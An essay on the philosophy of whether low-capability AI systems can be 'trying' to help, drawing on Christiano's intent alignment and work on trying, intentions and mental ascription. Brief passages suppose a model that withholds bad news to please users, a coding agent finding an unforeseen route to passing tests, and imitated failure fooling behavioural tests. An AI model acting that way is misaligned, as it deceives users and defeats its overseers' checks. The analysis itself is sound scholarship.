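# Whether AI systems of low capability can be trying to help people

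## What does it mean to say that an AI is trying to help?

Artificial intelligence (AI) alignment is the problem of building AI systems whose aims agree with those of the people they work for. Researchers define the term in several ways. In one influential definition, from Paul Christiano's *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), an AI A is aligned with an operator H, the person it works for, when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan on the AXRP podcast, Christiano called this property by a more specific name, intent alignment.

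The definition depends heavily on the word "trying". People try to do things, and perhaps dogs do too, but few would say that a pocket calculator tries to get its sums right. Many AI systems fall between these cases, and Christiano noted in brackets that alignment becomes hard to talk about at very low capabilities. The questions are whether he was right and which systems his remark covers.

Christiano starts with a human assistant who does their utmost to give H what H wants. Such a person still makes mistakes. They may misunderstand an instruction, fail to foresee a side effect because they know too little about the world, or foresee it and not realise that H would mind. Christiano even allows that an aligned AI might build an unaligned one while trying to build an aligned one. Such mistakes don't make an assistant less aligned, because he uses the word to describe motives, not knowledge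 or ability. A motive here is what a system is trying to bring about, while capability is what it can do when it makes full use of its abilities. An assistant who learned everything about H would make fewer mistakes and so be a better assistant, but would be no more aligned.

One reason to draw the line there is that greater ability makes an assistant better for people if it is willing to help, but worse for them if it is not. The stereotypical bad case that Christiano described to Filan is a system that wants paperclips while people want to flourish, and the more competent such a system is, the worse the resulting compromise will be for people. In a 2018 post he also argued that a broader definition would include many problems that he thought were less urgent and that probably call for quite different techniques. He partly retracted this argument in the comments, writing that a definition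 is a bad way to decide what people should work on, but he still wanted to keep the problems separate because they seemed to him different in kind.

### Apples and oranges

"Trying to do what H wants" has two readings, which philosophers call *de dicto* and *de re*. Read *de dicto*, it means that A aims to do whatever H wants, under that description. Read *de re*, it means that A is trying to do some particular thing that H in fact wants. Christiano intends the *de dicto* reading. In his example, A believes that H likes apples and goes out to buy some, but H prefers oranges. Christiano counts A as aligned because A is trying to do what H wants in the *de dicto* sense. The *de re* reading is false in this case, because A is trying to buy apples and H doesn't want that.

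The reverse case is also possible, and it matters more for weak systems. Suppose that A buys oranges on every trip, whoever sends it, and H happens to like oranges. Then A is trying to do what H wants, but not because H wants it. A chess program might pass the *de re* test in this way, because if it tries to do anything, it tries to win, and its owner would like it to win. To pass the *de dicto* test, it would need some understanding that it has an owner with wishes. Christiano calls the *de re* reading defensible too, so much of the difficulty with weak systems comes from his choice of the *de dicto* reading.

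He infers from that choice that an assistant that aims at whatever H wants will also care about finding out what that is. It should decide whether to ask about apples and oranges by weighing how much H cares, how sure it already is, and how annoying the question would be. It can misjudge this too, and fail to ask when it should have, but still be aligned.

### Where a motive would come from

Christiano calls his definition extremely imprecise, partly because he finds it unclear how to apply words like "intention", "incentive" or "motive" to an AI system. He finds "what H wants" even more problematic than "trying". The way developers make these systems adds to the difficulty. Most current AI systems are neural networks, which consist of many simple, connected calculations that depend on numbers nobody sets by hand. In training, a computer runs the network on many examples and adjusts the numbers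 a little at a time to raise or lower a chosen quantity, called the training objective. Nobody writes a motive into the system, so nobody can look one up afterwards. Christiano thinks it is a mistake to say that the system is simply trying to achieve its training objective.

A language model is a neural network that developers first train to predict how a passage of text continues. They then usually train it further, in a stage called post-training, to answer questions and follow instructions, which turns it from a general text predictor into the kind of assistant that people talk to. An assistant's propensity is what it tends to attempt, whether or not it succeeds. Anyone can observe this, and it is good evidence about the assistant's motive, but the same behavior can come from different motives, just as an employee may stay late out of devotion or because the boss is still in the building.

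### Motivation and competence

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, wrote in reply to Christiano's post that the goal is to build AI systems that do what people want them to do. He said researchers had usually split this goal into definition (stating exactly what behaviour is wanted) and optimisation (finding a way to obtain it). He took Christiano to be proposing a different split, into motivation (building a system that is trying to do what people want) and competence (making it good enough to succeed).

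Shah had several reasons for liking the new split. He could easily imagine one person sincerely trying to help another, but he could not imagine anyone working out the optimal behaviour for another person's goals, let alone carrying it out. A powerful optimiser that pursues a slightly wrong definition to the letter may cause very bad outcomes, while a well-meaning system that lacks some competence is more likely to cause slightly bad ones. The split also leaves room for the system and the person to talk to each other along the way. He saw the loss of precision as a drawback, since researchers can describe optimisers mathematically but not good will. Other researchers have objected that motive and competence cannot be separated so neatly.

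Shah thought the new split was easier to apply to a system without much capability, though he added that the system probably does need some. His example was a program that recognises handwritten digits. It is useful, but he did not find it meaningful to talk about whether it is "trying" to help anyone. The older split works rather well for that program, because the wanted behaviour is easy to define (give the right digit) and training is a way to obtain it. So Shah's claim fits modest assistants better than it fits classifiers.

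His example is close to the one Christiano gives in brackets. Christiano wrote that if an assistant cannot recognise H or communicate with H, it "may not be meaningful" to ask whether it is aligned with H. This allows a system to be neither aligned nor misaligned, but some of his other wordings do not. He told Filan that a system is misaligned if it is not trying to do what people want. Read literally, this makes the digit recogniser misaligned, assuming it is not trying to do anything. In the discussion under the 2018 post, he offered a more careful formula, on which A is aligned with H if everything A is trying to do is what H wants. He was not satisfied with that formula either. Read literally, it makes the digit recogniser aligned, because a program that is not trying to do anything is not trying to do anything H doesn't want. It would be unfair to rely heavily on the exact wording of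 remarks he made in conversation about powerful systems. Still, the three wordings classify the same simple program differently, so the answer has to come from an account of what trying is. For things that do not even resemble optimisers, Christiano prefers the word "benign".

### What "low capability" can mean

There is no single scale on which an AI system can have "very low capabilities." *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the performance of leading systems "jagged" because they could answer expert-level questions in mathematics and science, but in February 2026 they still struggled to count the objects in an image. Someone who calls a system incapable may mean that it fails at the task, that it can do only one kind of task, or that it lacks the abilities it would need to have a motive to help.

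An AI can fail at a task it understands. For example, a shopkeeper gives a general-purpose assistant a photograph of a shelf and asks how many jars are on it, to work out how many to order. The assistant could have explained what the number was for, but it reports 31 jars when there are 34. On Christiano's definition, the miscount does not make the assistant any less aligned, as in the apples example.

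Not everyone uses the word that way. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, describe three ideals that go by the name. Under the one they call Task Reliability, an AI is aligned if it does what its developers want it to do, and misaligned insofar as its outputs fall short of the most competent outputs possible. The three missing jars would then be a small misalignment. Under this ideal no system is too weak to judge, because there is always an output to mark, and the puzzle in Christiano's brackets never arises. It does arise under Takeover Avoidance, the ideal closest to his own, which concerns the effects that a system is optimising for. (Their remaining ideal, Social Judiciousness, is about whether AI systems in use make undesirable trends in society worse.)

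A narrow system can do only one kind of task, however well it does it, whereas a generally capable system is competent at most kinds of intellectual task. A program that only books meeting rooms might keep track of who is asking, query a request that could mean two different days, and find another room when the projector breaks. It is debatable whether these routines amount to recognising a person, but the program's inability to write poetry or play chess is no reason to say they don't, just as specialising doesn't make a person less willing to help.

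The digit recogniser is also narrow, but it may be nearly free of error, so by the everyday measure it is very capable. However, its input is a grid of pixels and its output is one of ten labels, and neither represents the person who wants the digits read. Recognising that there is a person to help is one of the prerequisite abilities, which a system needs in order to have the motive at all. A broad range of other abilities doesn't guarantee these. A text predictor fresh from its initial training can continue a contract, a recipe or a love letter, but it also treats a question that someone types as text to continue. It may answer the question, or it may just as easily add four more, as if the passage came from an exam paper. Despite the model's range, it is far from obvious whether anything in it corresponds to a person in need of an answer.

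Christiano's example of an assistant that can neither recognise nor communicate with H concerns abilities a system needs before it can try to help. It gives no reason to avoid asking whether a system is aligned just because the system often fails or does only one thing. His phrase "very low capabilities" could also describe such systems, so a reader who takes the phrase without the example will exempt too many systems from the question.

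### The systems in question in late 2026

In the discussion with Christiano, Shah wrote that probably all systems based on deep learning (neural networks with many layers) were too weak for coherent talk about their motivation. He was writing before developers had turned language models into assistants for the public. By February 2026, according to Bengio and colleagues, at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week. An assistant of late 2026 that asks which of two files the user meant, and adjusts its work to the answer, recognises and communicates with its operator in any sense that the remark in brackets plausibly requires. It may or may not be trying to help, but nobody can dismiss the question on the ground that the system is too weak.

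The remark still applies to less capable systems: narrow ones such as game players and image classifiers, small language models that can converse but soon lose the thread, and text predictors that have had no post-training. Small models matter to research because they are cheap to train and comparatively easy to analyze. Researchers use them for experiments they could not afford to run on the largest models, including experiments meant to reveal how an AI comes to have one motive and not another. If a small model is not trying to do anything, such an experiment has measured something other than a motive, and its result may not carry over to an assistant that has one.

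## Can one try to do what one is unable to do?

An assistant that miscounts the jars on a shelf can usually count, so few people would deny that it tried. It is less clear whether an agent can try to do something it is unable to do. If trying required the ability to succeed, a weak system's failures would show that it was never trying, and there would be little reason to ask about its motives. Philosophers have long discussed the same problem in people, mostly using cases of paralysis and numbness.

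### The arm that someone is holding down

William James, in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), collected physicians' reports of patients who had lost all feeling in a limb. They could still move the limb, but they had to watch it to know what it was doing. A patient of a Dr. Landry could easily touch his thumb to each of his fingers with his eyes open, but only by chance with his eyes closed. If someone stopped him mid-movement while his eyes were closed, he didn't notice, and he thought the limb had gone where he meant it to. Another patient, a boy, thought he was opening and shutting his hand while someone held it still. The patients probably made this mistake out of habit, because deciding to move and feeling the movement had gone together all their lives, and a numb limb sends no sensation to correct the impression.

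We would naturally say that these patients tried to move and failed. David-Hillel Ruben, in *The Physical Action Theory of Trying*, defends this by pointing to the patient's surprise when he opens his eyes and finds that his arm has not moved. Intending to move it would not by itself explain his surprise, because people often intend to do things and don't get round to them. He is surprised because he thought he had moved it, so he must have made some attempt.

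One could reply that the patient only believes he tried, and that this false belief would leave him just as surprised. Ruben thinks that anyone who believes he has tried to do something has in fact tried. He doesn't defend this at length, but he challenges anyone who denies it to explain how an otherwise rational person could be mistaken. This seems to be the weakest step in his argument, since the patient has just been wrong about whether his own arm moved. Still, the ordinary description, that he tried and his arm was held, is simpler than one on which he also imagined trying.

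When a person tries to move an arm that is being held, the muscles may still contract against the hand that holds it, so the person may be doing something. Philosophers who want a case of trying without doing anything turn to complete paralysis. They call it "naked trying" when a person tries to move but performs no action. Some deny that this ever happens, because they think that trying to do something always means doing something simpler to bring it about.

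Some medical evidence supports their view. James quotes the neurologist David Ferrier, who found that patients paralysed on one side, when asked to close the paralysed fist, would close the good one without realising it. A patient may also hold his breath and tense his chest. So some paralysed people who report a great effort are working hard with other muscles. But Ruben points out that this explains the feeling of effort, which is different from trying. He cites a patient who could not move his fingers and knew what he was trying to do, but "could not feel any effort in it at all".

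George Wilson and Timothy Cleveland deny naked trying in another way. Something must happen in the paralysed person's brain, and they count this as an action he performs in order to raise his arm, even if he knows nothing about brains. Ruben objects that many things must happen inside a person before he can act, and that not all of them are things he does. He allows that someone who raises an arm might be said to fire the neurons that make it rise, just as someone who turns on a light may unintentionally alert a burglar. But this can be said only of someone who has performed an intentional action, and the paralysed person has not.

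### Is trying part of every action?

Two books from 1980, Jennifer Hornsby's *Actions* and Brian O'Shaughnessy's *The Will*, drew a much more general conclusion from such cases. As Candlish and Wilson note, both hold that people try whenever they act, and both use unexpected paralysis to locate the trying in the brain. The reasoning is roughly as follows. A woman who doesn't know her arm is paralysed sets out to raise it. She tries, but nothing happens outside her brain. On a day when the arm is healthy, the same thing happens inside her and the arm also goes up. So the trying was inside her on both days, and the movement is a further event that follows if all goes well.

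Hornsby concluded that trying is always an internal event, and that not every case of trying is an action. O'Shaughnessy thought that an act of will begins in the brain and that a visible movement is only its "surface tip", a phrase that *Trying and Mental Causation* quotes.

One objection is that people seldom describe easy actions as trying. Wittgenstein wrote that when he raised his arm he did not usually try to raise it. Hornsby and O'Shaughnessy answer that a remark can be true without being worth making. It would be odd to say that a healthy person is trying to raise her arm, but only because nobody doubts that she can. *Are you trying?* questions whether the mere possibility of total failure means that every action involves trying. It discusses an example from Arthur Danto, who dials Jones's number, gets no answer, and says he will try again. If he gets through the second time, he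 has done nothing different, which suggests that he was trying both times. But he speaks of trying only after a call has failed, so the example may not apply to calls that nobody expected to fail.

Little of this argument matters for weak agents. Wittgenstein's side restricts the word "try" to cases where there is some doubt or difficulty, and there is doubt when an agent is likely to fail.

Kirk Ludwig, in *Let me go and try*, accepts naked trying, in which someone tries without acting, but denies that trying is an inner event. He thinks "she tried to open the door" is short for "she did something with the intention of opening the door", such as turning the knob, pushing or kicking. The phrase relates what she did to her aim. It does not name an extra ingredient called a trying, just as "she did something" does not name an ingredient called a something. The paralysed person began carrying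 out an intention to raise her arm. Ludwig says that this is not an action but is still something she did, since people also do other things that are not actions, like snoring or getting sunburned.

On Ludwig's account, we can say that someone tried without identifying an act of will, but trying still requires an intention and something the agent does guided by that intention. One of Ruben's examples supports the idea that the purpose is what counts. A man tries to stop a flood by starting a pump, lowering a barrier and closing a sluice, all of which are necessary. He performs three actions but makes only one attempt, and no single action is that attempt. Another man might have made the same sort of attempt with sandbags.

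### Trying to do what one believes impossible

The patients in James's reports believed that they could move. It may be harder to try when one is sure of failing. James seems to give two answers. At the start of his chapter on the will, he writes that if we want something but sense that we can't attain it, we merely wish for it. Later he reports that he can will a distant table to slide across the floor towards him, and that this is as genuine a case of willing as when he wills to write. In a footnote he admits that many people tell him they can't do this. He suspects that, unlike him, they can't put the impossibility out of their minds.

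Ludwig discusses a less eccentric example, adapted from Hornsby. Someone is convinced that she can't lift a certain stone, and she tries to lift it to prove this to a doubter. But trying to lift the stone seems to involve intending to lift it, and it seems irrational to intend what one thinks is impossible. Frederick Adams suggested that she is not really trying to lift the stone, only heaving with all her might to show that it can't be lifted. Ludwig thinks that she may really be trying, and that it can be rational to intend the impossible when the intention is useful for something other than success, as it is here, since she can't give her demonstration without it.

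He gives a similar answer to a case adapted from Alfred Mele. Suppose someone offers you a million euros to try to run a mile in under five minutes, and will pay whether or not you succeed. You then have an excellent reason to try, even though you may have no reason to run a mile that fast. To earn the money, you would have to run with the aim of finishing in under five minutes, even if you thought you had no chance and cared only about the money. Strolling round the track would not count. So an agent can be trying to achieve an aim that it adopted for the sake of something else.

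Michael Bratman gives a more complicated example. A player guides one missile with each hand, in two video games that are linked so that she can't hit both targets. She knows this, and wants to hit either one. Bratman says that she is trying to hit each target, although it would be irrational for her to intend to hit each. Ludwig replies that she is only trying to hit one or the other. He argues that guiding a missile towards a target is different from trying to hit it, and imagines a game in which the player can hit both targets but loses if she hits just one. Her hands might do exactly the same things in this game, so an onlooker who saw only her hands could not tell which game she was playing. But if she hit only one target, she would have achieved nothing that she was trying to do.

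### Does trying need a means?

The woman with the stone at least knows how people lift stones. Ludwig's example of trying without any such knowledge is wiggling one's ears. He sees someone else do it and tries it himself, knowing only what would count as success, not which muscles are involved or what it should feel like. He may contract no relevant muscle.

James would have disagreed, since he held that a creature can will a movement only after the movement has happened by accident or reflex and left an idea of itself in memory. He used ears as an example, writing that we can have no idea of their motion until they have moved. On his view, a man whose ears have never moved cannot yet will them to move, however often he has watched somebody else's. Ludwig requires only that the man know what would count as success, and he points out that people readily say they are trying in such cases. Neither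 writer requires the man to know which muscles would move his ears.

Ruben makes a related point about mistaken beliefs. A person who thinks a hopeless procedure will skin a cat can try to do it that way. Observers will call him silly, but they won't deny that he is trying. An agent can be trying to do something even if its means are useless, as long as it uses them for that purpose.

Wanting a result and preparing for it are not enough to count as trying. Someone who buys paint, intending to paint his house, is not yet trying to paint it, and a climber who flies to Kathmandu has not yet attempted Everest. Ludwig says that the agent must have begun to carry out the intention itself. This may be why James's table is a harder case than the stone. A person who heaves at a stone has started to do what lifting consists of, but it is unclear what would count as starting to make a table slide by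 will alone. James reports that he makes a bodily effort when he wills the table to slide, and that effort may be the only part other people would recognise as trying.

### What infants and chimpanzees make of a failed attempt

If people can try and fail, an observer may be able to tell what they were trying to do. Psychologists have tested whether young children and other primates can do this.

Andrew Meltzoff (1995), in *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, showed 18-month-old children an adult who tried to perform certain acts with objects and failed each time. In one, the adult pulled at the ends of a dumbbell-shaped toy, but a hand slipped off before the toy came apart. Other children saw the adult succeed, or saw control displays. When the children were given the objects, those who had seen only failures produced the intended acts about as often as those who had seen successes.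 In a second experiment, a mechanical device with pincers made the same movements on the dumbbell, and one pincer slipped off. Children who watched the device did not go on to complete the act in the same way, so the movements alone were not enough to prompt them.

Other experiments compared reactions to people who would not hand something over and people who could not. Tanya Behne and colleagues (2005) had an adult hand toys to infants and sometimes fail to hand one over. In some trials she was unwilling (for example, she held the toy out teasingly and took it back), and in others she was unable (for example, she kept dropping it). The infant got no toy in either case. Infants of nine months and older showed more impatience when the adult was unwilling, but six-month-olds did not. Josep Call and colleagues (2004) had run a similar test with chimpanzees, using food. The chimpanzees did more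 to get the food, and left sooner, when the person was unwilling than when the person seemed willing but clumsy.

Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello (2006) tested whether 18-month-olds would help an adult they saw struggling. The adult dropped an object and reached for it in vain, or had some other everyday difficulty. Many of the children helped, often by handing the object back, but they helped much less often when the adult had thrown the object down on purpose. Young chimpanzees raised by people also fetched out-of-reach objects, but they did not reliably help with the other kinds of problem.

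In all these experiments the adults were acting. Meltzoff's adult followed a script in which the hand had to slip, and only pretended to try to pull the toy apart. The results still show how children respond to apparent attempts, but the acting limits what anyone can infer from them about trying. A convincing imitation of a failed attempt produces the same response as a real one, which is a problem for anyone who wants to test an AI model for unwillingness by observing its behavior.

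### Intentions or patterns of behaviour

The animals, and perhaps the infants, may not think about aims at all. Povinelli and Vonk (2003), in *Chimpanzee minds*, argue that chimpanzees may sort behaviour into categories and learn what usually follows each one. A chimpanzee that sees bristling hair and pursed lips can expect a charge without any notion of anger. It might likewise learn that people who fumble with food tend to hand it over eventually, while people who pull it back do not. It would then wait for people who fumble and give up on people who pull the food back, without thinking about what either wanted.

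Povinelli and Vonk wrote before Call and colleagues published their results, but the argument applies to any experiment of this type. To work out that someone is unwilling, an animal must first notice how that person behaves, and noticing the behaviour is enough to explain the animal's response. More control conditions don't help, because each adds another difference in behaviour for the animal to notice. Povinelli and Vonk give the contrast between spilling juice by accident and pouring it out on purpose as an example of this problem, and say that similar problems arise in studies of infants.

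The proposed solution is to give the animal an experience that it could not have learned about by watching others. A chimpanzee would try on two buckets, one red and one blue, and find that it could see through only the blue one. It would then see people wearing the buckets for the first time. If it begged from the person in the blue bucket, it would probably be using its own experience to work out what that person could see. That would be evidence about seeing, but a test for intentions would need a comparable method, and it is not obvious what that would be.

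Povinelli and Vonk have a strong point about what the experiments show of the observer's mind, but it doesn't address the behavior of the person being observed. Even if a chimpanzee responds only to fumbling, people who are willing but unable fumble in ways that unwilling people usually don't. Failed attempts often contain evidence of what the person was trying to do, whether or not the observer recognizes it.

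### What the cases take for granted

According to the argument from paralysis, a person who raises her arm would still have been trying to raise it if the arm hadn't moved, and even if her muscles hadn't contracted. In each case, she still has the aim of raising it. The patient with the numb arm had been moving it for years and knew what he meant to do with it. The runner understands what a five-minute mile is, and even the man who can't wiggle his ears has seen it done.

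The primate researchers build a similar requirement into their definitions. *‘Unwilling’ versus ‘unable’*, a later study of Tonkean macaques, adopts a definition on which behaviour is goal-directed when it is determined mainly by goals the animal represents internally, rather than by outside stimuli. It adds that such behaviour would involve knowing what one's actions cause and wanting the expected result.

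So an agent can have tried to do something it was unable to do, but we need some reason besides the failure to think it had that aim. A coat sleeve pinned to a table also fails to rise, and nobody thinks it tried. When a program that reads handwritten digits mistakes a smudged 7 for a 1, the mistake doesn't show whether the program was trying to read the 7 or wasn't trying to do anything.

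## When is it right to say that a simple machine wants or tries anything?

Philosophers disagree about what justifies saying that a machine has an aim. A thermostat, a chess program, and a chat assistant illustrate their differences.

### Beliefs for thermostats

We can predict how a stone will fall from the laws of physics. We can also predict what something will do by treating it as a rational agent, which means working out what it would believe and want and expecting it to act accordingly. Daniel Dennett calls this the intentional stance. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) classes his view as interpretationism, which holds that a system has desires if its behaviour is complex enough and desires explain it best, whatever its internal structure. On this view, its desires are the goals its actions promote, and its beliefs are whatever would have to be true for those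 actions to promote them.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, discuss three of Dennett's examples. Saying that a stone wants to reach the ground doesn't help, because we would still have to explain why it follows a parabola, and Newton's laws already do that. The thermostat is a borderline case, because the mechanical description, "if the room is too cold, start heating", is about as simple as the goal, "keep the room near the chosen temperature". A game-playing program is a much clearer case of wanting. Part of AlphaGo, DeepMind's go-playing system, can play at a high level without looking ahead. A mechanical description of it would be mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but saying that it wants to win takes only a few words.

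The same goes for a strong chess program, which can only play chess. A chat assistant seems to pass too, since we can predict a good deal about its reply by supposing that it wants to answer the question.

John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", argued in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) that it is sometimes correct to ascribe beliefs, intentions and wants to a machine, "if done conservatively", and sometimes necessary to express what we know about its state. He gave the thermostat three possible beliefs (the room is too hot, too cold or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. He acknowledged that we can understand a thermostat without these, but compared the case to the number system, which works better when it includes zero and one even though we don't need numbers to count a single object.

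McCarthy also wanted to take mental qualities one at a time and ask when it is useful to ascribe each to a machine, instead of asking whether the machine has a mind. This helps with Christiano's remark about low capability, because a machine might want a warm room without being able to want anything for a person.

John Searle thought this was absurd. Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) reprints a passage in which he recalls asking McCarthy what his thermostat believed, reports the three beliefs, and says he admires McCarthy's courage. The joke assumes that thermostats obviously have no beliefs, so any theory that says they do must be wrong. McCarthy could reply that the only obvious thing is that they don't have beliefs like ours.

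Searle's more serious objection is about where meaning comes from. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, explains it with a thermometer that reads 22°C. The reading is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way. Someone who thinks there is a dog in the yard when there isn't is mistaken, but a thermometer with a wrong reading is only malfunctioning. Philosophers call the person's kind of meaning intrinsic and the thermometer's derived. Searle held that following rules for manipulating symbols is not enough for intrinsic meaning. On his view, none of the three machines wants anything merely because it runs the right program.

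### Inner states with a job to do

Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan also thought that having a mind takes more than an onlooker finding it useful to assume one, but they tried to describe in physical terms what else it takes. On Dretske's 1981 definition, a state carries the information that something is so if, given that state and suitable background conditions, it is certain to be so. Smoke, for example, carries information about fire. Carrying information isn't enough for belief, because smoke believes nothing and because beliefs, unlike information in this sense, can be false. Dretske therefore proposed that a mental state represents whatever it carried information about while the subject was learning. If the state later occurs when that thing is absent, it is wrong. Millikan proposed instead that a state represents something if natural selection favoured states of that kind because they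 corresponded to it.

A thermostat may contain a metal strip that bends with the temperature and switches the heating. The strip carries information and causes behaviour, but an engineer gave it that job. On this kind of account, the aim of keeping the room warm belongs to the people who made or bought the thermostat. Whether a chess program wants to win depends, on the same account, on its history. If a programmer wrote all its rules, it is like the thermostat. If it learned from its own games, training may have kept some of its internal states because they tracked something on the board that mattered for winning. Oddly, this means that two programs could play exactly the same moves while only one of them wants to win.

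Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training does for language models what selection does for animals. One of their main pieces of evidence is an experiment by Li and colleagues (2023), who trained a model on lists of moves in the board game Othello without giving it the rules or showing it a board. The researchers used probes, which are small programs trained to detect a particular fact from a network's internal activity. The probes identified whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. The model did equally well on games from the quarter of possible games that the researchers had left out of its training, so memory alone doesn't explain its success.

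So even a small model that handles only lists of moves seems to represent the board. But it is much less clear that it wants anything. It learned to continue lists, and it reliably produces legal moves. It might continue a losing game just as readily as a winning one.

### Does a chat assistant have stable desires?

Goldstein and Levinstein require dispositions to act as well as representations of the world. They quote Robert Stalnaker, for whom desiring something means being disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. A thermostat has a very stable disposition but hardly any representation of the world. Goldstein and Levinstein think the evidence that language models represent the world is strong, but the evidence that they have the right dispositions is inconclusive.

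One doubt is whether a system that only produces text can act at all. Goldstein and Levinstein don't find this very worrying, because a person who did everything through text could still want things. Besides, some language models control robotic arms. Others work as coding agents, which divide a large job into parts, write and test code, and try again when a plan fails. It is natural to say such an agent wants to give the user what they specified.

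They mention three complications. A coding agent's goals come from the user's prompt, it usually starts each session with no memory of earlier ones, and its behaviour depends on a mixture of initial training, later training and instructions, with no clear order of priority. The first two seem less important to whether it is trying to help. A helper's goals ought to come partly from someone else, as when a waiter wants to bring you soup because you ordered it, and it is possible to want something for only an hour. The mixture is a bigger problem, because it may leave the agent with separate habits and no overall aim.

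They take the doubt about instability most seriously. Murray Shanahan and others have pointed out that slightly rewording a prompt can greatly change a language model's behaviour. We would doubt that a person really wanted to help if they stopped whenever someone rephrased the request.

Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two replies. Each conversation may produce a separate agent, so that one wants to beat you at chess and another wants to write you a poem. Or the model may have one stable desire, such as pleasing the user, which leads it to say different things in different conversations, including things it doesn't believe. If each conversation has its own agent, we can't apply Christiano's definition to the model as a whole and must ask whether each agent is trying to help. If the model always wants to please, its motive is stable but doesn't meet the definition, because pleasing someone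 can mean keeping bad news from them.

### Can a language model mean what it says?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that language models don't have the intentions needed to communicate. Their standard for an intention is fairly low. Suppose Sita says that a bat is stuck in the window. She needn't have planned to communicate anything, as long as a thought about the animal, and not about sports equipment, led her to say it. They call this an implicit intention and claim that language models don't have even this.

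Part of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument is about how language models process text. Software first divides the text into tokens, which are words or other short pieces of text, and gives each a number. They say this loses information about which pieces have meanings, and that "bat" gets the same number whichever kind of bat the writer meant. The same sort of network can also process brain scans or amino acid sequences, and they think nothing available to the network indicates which kind of data it is processing. Since a language model's training consists entirely of predicting tokens, they conclude that if it intends anything, it intends to predict a token.

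They also compare how Sita and the model respond when someone asks for directions from Jackson Heights to New York University. Sita thinks of the two places, remembers a train that connects them, and mentions it because she wants to answer. The model calculates how likely each token is to come next, picks one partly at random, and repeats. Sita might word her answer in several ways that all mean the same thing, whereas the model may give contradictory answers on different occasions.

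Some of these points are weaker than they look. The code for "bat" starts out the same everywhere, but as Goldstein and Levinstein explain, the network then updates it repeatedly to reflect the words before it, so the code after a page about cricket will differ from the code after a page about caves. The Othello experiment also suggests that a system can learn about more than tokens by predicting tokens, since keeping track of the board is a good way to predict the next move. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that the same pattern of numbers might stand for many things besides a board. But a pattern of activity in someone's brain might also stand for many things, and they would need to explain why that isn't a problem for people.

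Even if they are right, their conclusion applies only to communication. A chimpanzee that reaches for food is trying to get it, even if it isn't telling anyone anything, and a chess program needn't mean anything by moving its bishop. The conclusion matters more for chat assistants, because much of their help is telling people things. An assistant that can't mean anything can't be trying to inform you, although it might still be trying to fix your code.

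### Sampling and choosing

Keshet's main subject is moral responsibility. He thinks a responsible agent must be able to regard its actions as its own and answer for them. Someone who makes a promise can later recognise that they have kept or broken it. A language model may write in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and defend breaking them in another. Keshet says it cannot reconcile the two positions or treat either as binding.

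Keshet doesn't think a model chooses what to say just because it can give different replies to the same prompt. He attributes the variation to sampling, in which the software draws the next token at random according to probabilities that the model has calculated. He argues that randomness makes an output less predictable but doesn't make the model its author. He also doesn't think that a model that writes out its reasoning is weighing reasons when it produces several solutions and keeps the most common one.

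A random draw is not a choice, but someone can use one while trying to do something. A woman who tosses a coin to decide which shop to go to for milk is still trying to buy milk. Developers can also turn off a model's random draw and always take the most likely token, and it would be strange if this gave the model desires or took them away. If the model chooses at all, it does so in the calculation that makes one continuation more likely than another.

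Keshet's case depends on his claim that the model's internal states mean nothing to the model. He allows that intrinsic meaning may have a physical basis, but argues that systems trained to predict tokens don't have it. In reply to Dennett, he says that treating something as if it had beliefs doesn't give it any. This is a fair objection to Dennett, but it leaves open what would give a physical system beliefs. Dretske and Millikan offer an answer on which the right kind of training might be enough. Keshet's standard is also high because it is meant for responsibility, and a toddler can try to reach a toy without being answerable for it.

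### Make-believe

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, agrees that what chatbots produce is literally meaningless, but he doesn't think people who talk to them are usually confused. A child can treat a doll as a baby without believing it is one. Mallory says the text on the screen is likewise a prop in a game of make-believe, and the chatbot is a fictional character in that game. He applies this to ELIZA, an early program that imitated a psychotherapist. ELIZA's creator thought his secretary was deluded when she asked him to leave the room while she typed to it, but Mallory compares her to someone who cries at the theatre.

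We can learn about the real world from such a game. People talk of asking a calculator a question and getting an answer, and they get correct sums because its display reliably matches the results of arithmetic. "Siri says that the film is on at 8pm" is literally false on Mallory's view, but it can still help you get to the cinema on time. We could treat "the assistant wants to help me" in the same way, as true of the character but not of the software.

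Mallory limits his theory to the chatbots that existed when he was writing, and he treats whether neural networks contain representations as a separate question. His account also works better for conversation than for work that nobody is watching. Suppose a coding agent runs overnight and finds a way round a problem that nobody foresaw. Someone who assumed that it wanted the tests to pass could have predicted this, even though no one was there to play a game of make-believe. A fictionalist could say that the agent really has a disposition to get the tests to pass, and that only the word "want" is fictional. But the fictionalist would then have little left to disagree with Dennett about, since Dennett thinks that wanting consists in this sort of predictable pattern.

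### Agent or device?

People easily see minds where there are none, so it would be useful to have a test that doesn't depend on anyone's impressions. Orseau and colleagues turn the intentional stance into a calculation that compares two explanations of the same behaviour. A device follows a rule that links what it meets to what it does next. An agent has a goal and usually takes whichever action serves it best. The observer doesn't know which rule or goal to expect, so the calculation takes a weighted average over all the candidates:

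D = Σ w(r) × P(actions | inputs, rule r)

A = Σ w(g) × P(actions | inputs, goal g)

D is the probability of the observed actions if the system is a device, and A is their probability if it is an agent. The weights w show how plausible the observer found each rule or goal beforehand. The agent needn't be perfect. It takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε, and the calculation averages over different values of ε. If the observer starts by thinking that an agent and a device are equally likely, Bayes' rule gives:

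P(agent | actions) = A / (A + D)

The researchers tested this by moving a triangle around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each possible goal was to reach one of the balloons, and the possible rules depended on what was in front of the triangle and which way it had last moved. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, its path was about 940 times more likely for an agent than for a device. When it went round in circles or turned whenever it met a wall, the device explanation was much better. In another test, it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although the shortest route took 36. The agent explanation was still favoured by almost 100,000 to 1, so a system can pursue a goal quite badly and still count as an agent.

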